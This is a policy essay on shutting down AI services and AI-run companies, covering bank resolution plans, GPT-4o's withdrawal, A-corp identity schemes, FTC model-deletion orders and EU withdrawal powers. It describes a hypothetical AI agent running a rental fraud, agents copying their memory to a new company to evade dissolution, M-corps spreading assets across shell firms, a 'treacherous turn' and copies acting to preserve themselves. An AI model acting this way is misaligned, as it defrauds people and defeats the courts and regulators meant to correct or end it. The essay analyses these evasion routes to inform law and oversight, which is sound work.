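Republican staff wrote this account while investigating a Democratic administration in an election year, and the committee did not adopt their report. The Justice Department gave them none of its records, so they had to infer its motives from what Treasury officials wrote. But Holder had told the Senate much the same thing in March 2013, saying that when prosecuting a bank might damage the economy, "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". Two months later he said the remark had been misconstrued and that no bank was too big to jail.

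The emails and testimony also show how little anyone knew about D. The Justice Department asked the Treasury what a criminal case would do to the financial system, and the Treasury said it could not give a meaningful assessment. Many of the warnings came from British officials, who had good reason to be pessimistic because their own economy would have suffered.

Large banks did later plead guilty. In May 2014 Credit Suisse admitted helping Americans evade tax and paid $2.6 billion. Prosecutors had first consulted regulators about letting it keep its licences. The bank stayed in business, which fits Markoff's view that companies usually survive convictions, but prosecutors could convict it partly because regulators were not going to close it.

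### Resolution plans and Credit Suisse

After the financial crisis of 2008, governments tried to reduce the disruption that closing a large bank would cause. A resolution plan sets out in advance how to close such a bank without stopping the services others depend on. The bank identifies those services, such as payments and deposits, and arranges its subsidiaries so that they can be sold or closed separately. Its contracts with suppliers must continue if the authorities take over. It must also issue bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares, so that investors rather than taxpayers absorb the losses.

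In the standard plan, officials take control over a weekend, cancel the existing shares and convert the bonds into new ones. The bank opens on Monday with new capital, and new managers shrink or sell it over the following months. Regulators designed these plans for insolvency, but a bank that officials can safely close for insolvency is also easier to close for crime, since its customers need the same services in both cases.

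The plans are hard to get right. In 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five of the country's eight largest banks. The main test of a plan for a global bank came in March 2023, when customers were pulling billions out of Credit Suisse every day after years of losses and scandals. The Swiss authorities had prepared to use their resolution plan for the bank. Instead, on 19 March, they announced that its rival UBS would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets, and the central bank offered very large emergency loans. The regulator also wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds.

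The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, later said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, disagreed in part. In its review that October, it called resolution an option the Swiss could have carried out, though it also found problems, including legal uncertainty about converting bonds held by American investors.

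If the Board was right, the plan had made it technically possible to close the bank, but officials still didn't dare to try. They had one weekend, no example to follow and a willing buyer. Selling the bank also made the next such decision harder, as Andersen's collapse had done. Switzerland now has only one global bank, with a balance sheet about twice the country's annual output, and no domestic rival could take it over.

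### Which AI services would be hard to end

Some writers already put AI companies in this category. *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario*, a 2024 opinion piece in West Hawaii Today, called OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and a few others "too big to fail" because large companies and the national security industry depended on them. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the American think tank New Consensus, adds that banks use AI to detect fraud and decide on loans, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the supply of computing power. Neither measures how long a customer would need to replace a supplier, which largely determines D.

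New Consensus is at least as worried about financial losses. Banks lend to the private funds that finance AI firms, some of those loans are secured on chips that would lose value in a crash, and pension funds hold a lot of technology stock. Closing a large AI company could therefore cause losses even if every user found a substitute immediately. These losses depend on how much investors have put into the company, so better arrangements for its users would not remove them.

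Users can depend on a provider, a particular model, or a company that an AI agent happens to run. Each kind of dependence would make a different decision difficult.

A provider, such as OpenAI or a cloud-computing firm, is probably the hardest to close. On 20 October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's data-centre regions disrupted thousands of services for much of a day, including several British banks. A model provider should be easier to replace, because several firms sell similar models and a customer can send the same request to any of them, but few customers seem to switch. Menlo Ventures, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, surveyed firms building on AI models in mid-2025 and found that 11 per cent had changed provider in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. This could mean that switching is difficult or just that customers were satisfied,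 and the market changes so fast that the figures may be out of date.

Withdrawing a model is much easier if its provider offers another, but it can still go badly. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model for most ChatGPT users, from its consumer apps. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described a forum full of unhappy users the next day. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised notice before any future removal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

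OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o worked. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that some users had needed time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth, and that it had since built more of that warmth, and more control over style, into newer models. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who could not choose the model, it understates the share of users with access who still wanted it. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 per cent could also mean several hundred thousand people.

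GPT-4o also still existed, and developers could use it through OpenAI's programming interface, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. OpenAI offers organisations that rely on older models access to some of them for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

The episode is only a rough guide to what would happen if the state ordered a withdrawal, because OpenAI was free to change its mind and lost little by doing so. Still, it shows that users' attachment can reverse a sudden withdrawal even when a newer model is available. OpenAI completed the withdrawal six months later, with two weeks' notice and improved substitutes, but an official who wanted to remove a harmful model overnight would not have those six months.

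An AI-run company can be easy to close even if the company that provides its model is not. Suppose an agent built on a popular model runs a small online pharmacy. Closing the pharmacy would inconvenience its customers, who could go to another, but would not affect the model's other users. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for small AI-run companies with ordinary competitors. It is less plausible if the company controls something scarce, such as the only dispensary in a remote district or the records that a hospital needs every day.

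Small companies could also become hard to close if many of them relied on the same AI agent. If a thousand pharmacies used one agent and it began approving dangerous prescriptions, officials could easily close any one pharmacy but might not dare to close all thousand in a week. Customers of a single closed pharmacy could go to the others, so closing them all at once would cause far more disruption than the sum of a thousand separate closures. Officials would face much the same choice as with one dominant firm.

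### A resolution plan for an AI service

A bank's plan has to deal with losses. A plan for an AI service would mostly have to deal with time, because customers need to keep working while they move to something else. It would need at least the following:

- A list of the customers who could not safely stop at once, with the number of days each could manage without the service.
- A substitute for each of those customers, tested on their actual work. Two models that score equally on a benchmark may still handle the same hospital's notes differently.
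- A way to export what customers have built up, such as chat records, instructions and an agent's memory, in a form that a competitor's system can read.
- Money set aside to pay for computing and staff during the transition, and contracts that oblige the cloud supplier to continue serving an administrator.
- An administrator with the passwords, the model weights and enough engineers to run the service safely. Engineers can leave for a rival at any time, so the plan would also have to give key people a reason to stay.

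In the earlier example, closing the dominant payment firm would prevent $2 billion of harm but cause $30 billion of disruption. Suppose a plan keeps the service running for 60 days while shops move to other suppliers, and this cuts the disruption to $1.5 billion. The fraud continues during those 60 days, so closure now prevents only about $1.84 billion of harm. That still exceeds the disruption, so the authority can carry out its threat. The plan would fail if the shops needed nine months, because the fraudsters would take $750 million in that time. Closure would then prevent only $1.25 billion of harm, which is less than the disruption.

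European law already contains parts of such a plan, though it mainly covers how customers can leave a supplier. Since January 2025 banks and insurers in the European Union have had to prepare exit plans for the technology services that support their critical functions. In November 2025 regulators listed 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist developer of AI models. Separate rules require cloud suppliers to help departing customers take their data with them. These laws make it easier for one customer to switch, but they do not ensure that other suppliers have enough capacity if all of a supplier's customers leave at once.

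New Consensus has proposed a process closer to resolution for the provider itself. The government would designate major AI and computing firms as "Systemically Important Technology Institutions". If one failed, the state would convert it into a public research utility instead of bailing it out or breaking it up for sale. Levies on the industry would pay for this. The state would value the firm by its equipment and proven intellectual property, not its market price, so that shareholders could not profit from a bubble.

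The proposal responds to financial failure, so a profitable company that did serious harm might never trigger it. No one seems to have published a full plan for closing an AI provider as a punishment. Conversion to a public utility could still help in a case like HSBC's, where the public needed the service but not the people who had mismanaged it. It would help less if the harm came from the model, because new managers using the old weights would supply the same system to the same customers.

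## What would have to end: the charter, the agent or the weights

Premise 4 is that if software runs a company, ending the company also disables the software. Alexander and Simon need this to be true for the power to dissolve AI-run corporations to work as an off-switch in practice. But whether the software stops depends on what the receiver finds and on who else has a copy.

### Three layers that can end separately

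Imagine a Delaware LLC called Marlow Stays, which rents out holiday flats. An AI agent manages it, and many of the flats do not exist. The agent takes deposits, stalls the customers who complain and finds new ones. An order to "shut down Marlow" could mean ending any of the following:

| Layer | What it is at Marlow | What it takes to end it | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | The registered company, which owns the bank account and signs the contracts | A court order or the owners' decision | The agent and the weights |
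| Agent | The running program, with its instructions, memory and passwords | Stopping the program and erasing every copy of its instructions and memory | The company and the weights |
| Weights | The model file that the agent runs on | Erasing every copy, whoever holds it | The company, and an agent that needs another model |

The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while an agent's instructions and memory are mostly text and might fit in an email attachment. For Marlow, the text is more valuable because it records which advertising sites never check a listing, which excuses stop customers from calling their bank, and how to reach 40,000 past guests. A different model could use the same text to continue the fraud, perhaps a little less skilfully.

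### When one layer ends and the others continue

Suppose a court cancels Marlow's registration. The next day the owner registers Seaview Stays, copies the agent's instructions and memory across, and gives it a new bank account. The same software is now committing the same fraud, so the owner has defeated the sanction. Premise 4 is false here, and an ordinary dissolution order does not change that. The court could also forbid the owner to use the agent again, and a receiver could claim its memory as company property. Those orders would work if the owner obeyed them or if the receiver found the only copy.

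The court might instead let the company continue but order it to replace the agent, much as a New York judge barred Wayne LaPierre from the NRA's payroll without dissolving the NRA. Victims would still have a company to collect from. But the fraud may return if the owner gives the new agent the same instruction as the old one, to bring in as many deposits as possible. It is also unclear what counts as a replacement. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced its planks one by one. An agent may receive updated weights, revised instructions and new memories until nothing of the original remains, and no particular change marks the point where it became a different agent. Marlow could claim to have complied after a routine software update. A useful order would therefore have to address the model, the instructions and the memory separately.

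Deleting the weights works only if no other copy exists. If Marlow rents its model from a developer, it has no weights to delete. The developer could withdraw the model, but only by taking it from every other customer too. If Marlow downloaded a published model, it can delete the file and download it again the same day. Courts and regulators have ordered companies to delete models, but such an order binds only the companies it names.

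The hardest case is a model that also runs a thousand innocent companies. Withdrawing it would disrupt all of them and might not fix the fault, which may lie in something they don't share. An investigator could test this by giving Marlow's instructions and memory to a different model, and giving Marlow's model the instructions of an honest letting agency. If only the different model cheats, the fault is probably in Marlow's instructions or memory, and deleting the weights would stop a thousand honest businesses without fixing it. If only Marlow's model cheats, even with honest instructions, the other companies may be in danger too, and the developer is the better target. If neither cheats, the fault may come from the combination of Marlow's model with its instructions and memory.

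Real agents could be harder to separate into parts. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose base model comes from one company, further training from another and data from a third. When such an agent fails, each supplier can blame the others.

### Thin and thick identity

A court must identify who or what caused the harm before it can end the right thing. Arbel and colleagues divide this into two problems. "Thin" identity means knowing which human is behind an AI system's act. Banks similarly check customers' identities so that investigators can later connect a payment with a person. "Thick" identity means knowing which AI actor committed the act, where an actor is a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals.

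Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough, because the humans often can't control their agents or pay for the damage. The human may be dead, abroad or judgment-proof, and even a careful owner cannot review every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. They compare the owner to Walmart. If a Walmart employee murders people, the company may sometimes be liable, but the law also punishes the employee, who had direct control over whether anyone was killed.

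They explain thick identity with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Then Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, or give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law has to treat the indifferent twins as two agents and the cooperating twins as one.

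It is hard to know how copies of an AI system are related. They may share a goal or compete with one another. A copy of an agent may include only the weights, or also the instructions and a record of what the agent has done. Some copies exist for seconds and others for years. Two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot yet reliably read an AI system's goals from its weights.

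### How an A-corp is meant to identify its agents

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp so that nobody would have to answer these questions. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities, and a later sale of the company would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The AI manager would receive a secret digital key and could issue and revoke tokens, which are more limited credentials. An act would count as the company's only if it carried a signature made with the key or a token. One copy of the agent might get a token for inspecting network settings, and another a token for spending up to $100. A public registry would hold the information needed to check signatures, so a bank could verify one in a fraction of a second without knowing which copy of which model had produced it.

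If something went wrong, investigators could follow the signatures from the token to the main key, and from the company to its owners, which provides thin identity. The company could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority, because the subordinate would not exist in law. The owners would normally risk only their investment, though courts could make them pay more if they had used the company for fraud or given it too little capital.

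Thick identity is supposed to emerge from control of resources. An agent needs money and, above all, computing power to pursue any goal. The agent with the main key could lose both by giving a broad token to an agent with different goals, which might spend the company's money or do harm that the company must pay for. It therefore has reason to give broad powers only to agents with the same goals, and narrow tasks to the others. A company whose manager chooses badly will run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to act as coherent agents that respond to legal penalties.

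This mechanism favours coherence more clearly than honesty, since an A-corp whose agents all cooperated in a profitable fraud would also survive, at least until someone caught it. The argument also depends on the agents' goals staying fairly constant. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a critique of the proposal, accepts its diagnosis but argues that the proposal wrongly assumes persistent agents with stable levels of intentionality. If Marlow's agent changed markedly every time its memory grew or its developer updated the model, a court might punish a company that no longer contained the agent that had committed the fraud.

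### Whether the end of an A-corp binds the AI

Arbel and colleagues propose to define an AI's survival as the survival of its A-corp. By this definition, if a developer stops one copy and the A-corp continues, the AI has not shut down. If the law dissolves the A-corp, the result is "genuine shutdown, regardless of whether some weights persist somewhere". That would make premise 4 true by definition. They concede that the definition is incomplete, since a copy might act to preserve itself whatever happens to the A-corp. The definition also does not stop anyone from running the software after the A-corp is dissolved.

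Their practical argument is stronger. They compare copied weights with no company behind them to DNA in a test tube, because the weights do nothing unless somebody pays to run them. A firm that sells computing power would rather deal with an A-corp, which it can sue, than with an "unbanked" agent, which it can't. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone copy could prosper in legitimate markets.

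But the agent does not have to operate alone. If Marlow had been an A-corp, the owner of another A-corp could load the instructions and memory of Marlow's agent and issue it a new token. Banks would find the token valid, and the registry would show nothing wrong, because it records only companies, owners and keys. The system is designed so that nobody has to ask which agent is behind a signature. That is convenient while the A-corp exists, but it leaves the law with no way to recognise the agent after the A-corp ends.

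If the same human owned both companies, the ownership records would reveal the connection, and officials could refuse the second registration. Thin identity would therefore be the main barrier keeping Marlow's agent out of business. The digital certificates would add little, because they would mark two copies of one agent as separate agents. If those copies share a goal but run separate A-corps, they resemble the cooperating twins, and by Arbel and colleagues' own reasoning the law should punish both companies together. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues doubt that AI systems would form an A-corp for every copy, because each would need registration and capital and because dividing a business hampers its work. Those burdens might deter an ordinary business from splitting itself up, but a fraudster gains more from doing so.

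The agent could also deal with people who don't ask for a signature. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would fail because some buyers and sellers want anonymity, others prefer not to know, and someone hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it. They propose eventually making registration compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public. Businesses would have to check credentials, and those that didn't might share liability for any resulting harm. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has warned that companies run by algorithms could move to the least regulated jurisdictions. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries can control access to their markets and computing power. That would constrain a company that needs American customers or data centres, but only weakly constrain an agent that can work on hardware elsewhere and take payment in cryptocurrency.

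They answer other objections at length. They reply to the charge that they treat software as human by saying that they only need AI systems to behave as if they had goals. Another objection is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop. They argue that an A-corp holds its resources where the law can confiscate them, and that an AI with a lawful way to prosper has less reason to turn against the law. They also expect other A-corps to help defend a legal order that benefits them. If A-corps came to dominate the economy, they reply, humans could still tax and regulate them. They had earlier promised to address "criminal evasion through identity-switching", which is the most important objection for premise 4, but they never do.

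### Identity friction and the arrest of ships

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assemble to suit a particular problem. They are most concerned about agents without owners. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm when there is no human to sue.

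Punishing the agent itself is difficult because it lacks what some writers call "identity friction". A person can't easily change fingerprints or relatives, so a banned director remains recognisable. A punished agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to forming a phoenix company, and conclude that institutions would have to create artificially the friction that humans have by nature.

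Maritime law provides a precedent for holding a thing liable. A claimant can sue a ship itself and ask a court to arrest it, which prevents it from leaving port. The owner can free the ship by providing security for the claim, but if nobody does, the court can sell it and pay the claimants from the proceeds. Because the court has control of the ship, this can work even when the owner is hiding behind shell companies on another continent.

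Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating money or "arrest" its core software. The money is the better target, because copies of the software could keep running elsewhere after the arrest, which isn't possible with a ship. Arrest also doesn't usually put a ship out of service. The court sells it free of earlier claims and it sails on under a new owner, which suits creditors who want to be paid. If a court auctioned Marlow's agent, the proceeds could compensate some victims, but the buyer could resume the fraud and harm more people.

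Many countries allow a claimant to arrest another ship with the same owner, so shipowners often limit their losses by putting each ship in a separate company. South Africa has responded by letting claimants arrest ships under common control. Putting every AI agent in its own company would be much cheaper than buying ships, and courts would need a similar rule to reach other agents under common control.

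Because software is so easy to copy, Leibo and colleagues propose requiring each agent to hold a registered title, which would be hard to copy. The title would be a licence to take part in the economy, and a court could revoke it. They outline two versions. In what they call an individualist system, every agent has a permanent identifier and perhaps a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct. An agent that loses its title becomes a kind of outlaw, and anyone who deals with it also risks punishment. In a relational system, an agent can operate only if a supervisor and an organisation vouch for it. If it does harm, they share the consequences, and agents later created from it face closer scrutiny.

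The relational system would make it harder for Seaview's agent to return under a new name, because it would need somebody respectable to vouch for it. But the system would also cast suspicion on other agents from the same line, including some that run innocent companies. Both systems depend on people refusing to deal with agents that have no title. Tankers carrying sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil, some under false flags, have kept trading because enough buyers want the cargo. An outlawed agent that sold something equally desirable could probably find customers too.

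### Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose any form of personhood for today's most advanced AI systems. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They call a company run by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands do business in the United States or the European Union. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state, already gives legal status to organisations governed by software. When a regulator pursues one M-corp, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them.

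Companies run by people, such as Standard Oil and Johnson & Johnson, have used similar tactics. The speed and the number of companies are new in the scenario. As Markovic notes, the tactic resembles a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one attacker operates many false identities, except that each identity here is a real company that can go to court.

The scenario has weak points. Every new company needs a bank account to hold ordinary money, and banks open accounts more slowly than software can form companies. American judges can also bind a sister company that knowingly helps another evade an injunction, even if the order doesn't name it. But someone still has to identify which new companies belong to the group before their money is out of reach. Nobody seems to have found a group like this in operation, and Markovic points out that Hoel and Aguirre are arguing for one side. Their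 scenario is therefore best treated as a test that a law for AI-run companies should pass.

At least four US states forbid AI personhood, according to Markovic, but those laws would not cover an M-corp, because it would be an ordinary company with software in charge.

### How fast each kind of business can return

Suppose the authorities take T days to close a business, and the business then takes R days to reopen under another name. If this cycle repeats, the business is open for T/(T + R) of the time.

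A version of Marlow run by people might employ ten clerks to write listings and answer complaints. After a closure, its owner must find new premises and either persuade the clerks to come back or train others, which might take 90 days. If the authorities take 120 days to close it each time, it is open for 120 of every 210 days, or 57 per cent of the time. The AI-run version can copy its agent in minutes, so most of the delay in reopening is the wait for a registration and a bank account. If that takes five days, it is open for 120 of every 125 days, or 96 per cent of the time, and an owner with a spare company ready would hardly have to close at all.

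These figures are invented, and 120 days is optimistic. Delaware took thirteen months to dissolve Paul Manafort's companies, even though nobody defended them. At that pace, even the human-run business would be open about four-fifths of the time.

The costs of starting again differ even more. A human-run firm has to pay for recruitment, training and rent before it takes its first deposit, while an AI-run firm pays a registration fee and a small computing bill. An honest company would also lose its name and its regular customers, whether people or an AI ran it. Fraudsters who prey on strangers need neither, so restarting quickly is most useful to the kind of business a court would want to dissolve.

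The law could slow down an AI-run firm when it needs a registration or a bank account. The firm can replace its management almost instantly, but officials and banks control registrations and accounts, and they can decide to be slower or more careful.

### What registration and agent IDs would change

Registration could help by shortening T or lengthening R. Suppose new companies have to name their owners, and a check connects Seaview with Marlow. Leibo and colleagues consider barring punished operators from creating new agents or putting their new agents on probation. If probation kept Seaview from taking deposits for 60 days, and closer monitoring then let officials close it within ten, the business would be open for 10 of every 70 days, or 14 per cent of the time. If Marlow's owner paid a stranger to register Seaview and nobody noticed, the figure would go back to 96 per cent.

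An Argentine bill shows how little weak registration might achieve. In May 2026 the government proposed "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter, put the word "Automatizada" in its name, and answer with its assets for harm done by its agents. But the bill would not create a registry of keys or require the company to disclose its ultimate owners, so a victim who knew only that some AI agent had taken a deposit might never learn which company to sue. This criticism is fair, although it comes from the inventors of a rival proposal, the A-corp.

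Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. Markovic reports that they also want a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor through an ID, like a car's number plate. The registry would mainly provide thin identity. California has already removed one defence that such a supervisor might try. Since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability there by arguing that it caused the harm on its own, though this helps victims only once they have found those people.

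A number plate works partly because the car also has a serial number stamped into its body, and software has no body to stamp. A registry could store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that is always the same for identical files. But changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different code, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Officials could therefore treat a matching hash as good evidence that two files are the same, but they could infer almost nothing from a mismatch about whether the agents are the same. To recognise Marlow's agent after a small alteration, they would have to compare owners, accounts, customer lists and habits, much as American trucking officials do when they look for chameleon carriers.

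IDs would probably work best on companies that want to remain in business. A bank or a data centre could refuse an agent that had no ID, so an honest company would have good reason to get one, but a dishonest company could borrow someone else's. Hoel and Aguirre admit they don't know how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the responsible human. Leibo and colleagues fear a market in which poor people sell their proof of being human to AI systems, and suggest making these credentials non-transferable. That would stop an outright sale, but the holder could still take a monthly fee to approve whatever the agent asked for.

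Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that it is also unclear how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. They suggest using the international standards against money laundering to cut M-corps off from banks. This seems more promising than asking every country to refuse to register them, because a company registered in a lax state usually still needs a bank that can deal with banks elsewhere.

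### Openly published weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In the household network case that Arbel and colleagues invented, the agents that probed the neighbours' routers ran on Qwen, a real family of models, many of them published, from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI released open weights in 2025, including a model small enough to run on a good laptop. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a judge could order the developer to take it down, and websites that host it could remove their copies, but no court could delete the copies on private machines. Many of these models also carry licences that their developers cannot revoke, so most users would be free to keep using them even if the developer were dissolved.

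Open weights also weaken the checks that developers could apply. Leibo and colleagues want the firms that supply base models to check an agent's credentials and any sanctions against it before letting it use the model. They assume that these suppliers are few, identifiable and already under control. But someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't have to go through its developer. Developers could train models to identify themselves voluntarily, but Arbel and colleagues doubt that this would last, and cite a version of OpenAI's published model from which users had removed most of the safeguards.

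Control over computing power would still matter for the largest open models, which need expensive chips that most people rent. It would matter much less for a model that runs on a laptop, and a model does not have to be very capable to write plausible advertisements for flats that do not exist. Arbel and colleagues' argument that an agent without resources is helpless therefore gets weaker as small models improve.

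Marlow's victims would gain little from the deletion of an open model, because the owner could switch to another one. Marlow's agent differs from other people's agents in its instructions and memory, and in the accounts and passwords that let it take money. Banks and websites can close the accounts and cancel the passwords. The instructions and memory are a few megabytes of text, and a court that wanted to destroy them would have to find every copy.

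## Orders to delete, withdraw or suspend an AI model

If the software that runs a company can survive the company's dissolution, a court or regulator could direct its order at the software instead. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies delete AI models, and the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the market. These powers were not meant for AI-run companies, but they show what happens when officials try to end a piece of software.

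### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users to profile voters. The order, as quoted by the law firm Locke Lord (2024), required the company to delete the data and any work product derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". Cambridge Analytica had become insolvent the year before and did not contest the case, so although the order set a precedent, it is poor evidence that deletion can stop a working business.

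The case against Everalbum, a San Francisco company, is a better test. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to businesses first as Ever AI and later as Paravision, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. The FTC alleged that the company had deceived users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC gave it ninety days to destroy every model developed even partly from illegally collected data. Earlier orders had been milder. When the FTC accused Google and YouTube of breaking children's privacy law, it let them keep the technology they had trained on the data, according to the law firm Weil (2021).

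Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because disgorgement means giving up the profits of wrongdoing. FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), reasoned that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from an algorithm built on it. On this reasoning, a model must be deleted because of how its developer obtained the training data. A harmless model trained on stolen photos would qualify, but the model behind Marlow Stays, the fraudulent letting company, would not, even if the agent had stolen many deposits, as long as the developer had acquired the training data lawfully.

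The FTC soon applied the remedy more widely. In 2022 it settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. WW had to destroy any models built on the data, although the case was not about algorithms (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022). In 2023 the FTC made similar demands of Edmodo, an education platform, and Ring, Amazon's home-camera company.

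The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to a case about what the software did. The FTC alleged that face recognition in Rite Aid's shops had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and that staff had followed or accused some of them. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct outside firms to do the same. A law article, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, treats Rite Aid as an expansion of the remedy and distinguishes orders based on how a company got its data from orders based on how it used its system. A court would need the second kind of order against most AI-run companies, since few of them would have trained a model.

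### How companies proved deletion, and what they kept

The FTC relied mainly on the companies' own reports. WW had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. In January 2022 Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had deleted the models. Mintz concludes that this "demonstrates that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms". It probably does, because a false report would have put the company at serious risk. But a company can show that it erased a particular file much more easily than it can show that no former employee kept a copy. Everalbum's reporting duties last for twenty years, which gives the FTC a long time to discover a false report.

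Copies held by other firms are harder to get deleted. Rite Aid had 60 days to identify everyone who had received its photos and videos and tell them to delete the material, according to The HIPAA Journal. Those firms had not signed the settlement, so if one had refused, the FTC might have had to bring a new case against it.

Everalbum also kept almost everything it needed to stay in business. When the settlement became public, the company said it had already closed the Ever app and released a new face-recognition model that used none of the app's photos. The order therefore destroyed models that the company had largely replaced. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a free-market legal group, asked whether such an order destroys the intellectual property in a model or only one implementation of it. Paravision still had its engineers, methods and customers, and continued to sell face recognition.

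The FTC objected to the misuse of people's photos, and the order addressed that by making the company delete the models it had built on them. But if the FTC had wanted to stop Paravision from selling face recognition, deletion alone would have done very little. The Rite Aid settlement was more effective in this respect because it combined deletion with a ban on using any replacement.

The FTC has since become less willing to use the remedy. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. That December the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. The order had barred a type of service but had not required deletion. The FTC decided that its own complaint had not described a violation of the law, according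 to Holland & Knight (2026). Commissioner Mark Meador said in 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" but that all options remained available, Law360 reports. The FTC still orders companies to delete data, as it did in June 2026 after a breach at an education technology company exposed the records of more than 10 million students, according to Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

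### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's strongest power over these models, set out in *Article 93*, is to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for finished AI systems. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from people who already have it or disabling it for them.

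None of these measures requires the developer to destroy the weights. A developer could stop offering the model in Europe, keep the file and go on selling access elsewhere. Although the Commission "requests" these measures, it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If a developer offers during a more formal dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

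The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings, show the evidence and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage. It can do this on a *prima facie* finding, which means that the evidence looks sufficient before the developer has answered it.

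CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to this emergency power when it was still a draft. It argued that the AI Act allows such measures only against finished AI systems, that the draft gave developers no right to be heard, and that blocking a model could disrupt the many products built on it. The Commission kept the power anyway. A provision of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, weakens the complaint about hearings by giving model developers the procedural rights of EU product-safety law. Under that law, an authority that acts without a hearing because of urgency must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. No court seems to have decided the more serious question of whether the Commission may block a model in this way at all.

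The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

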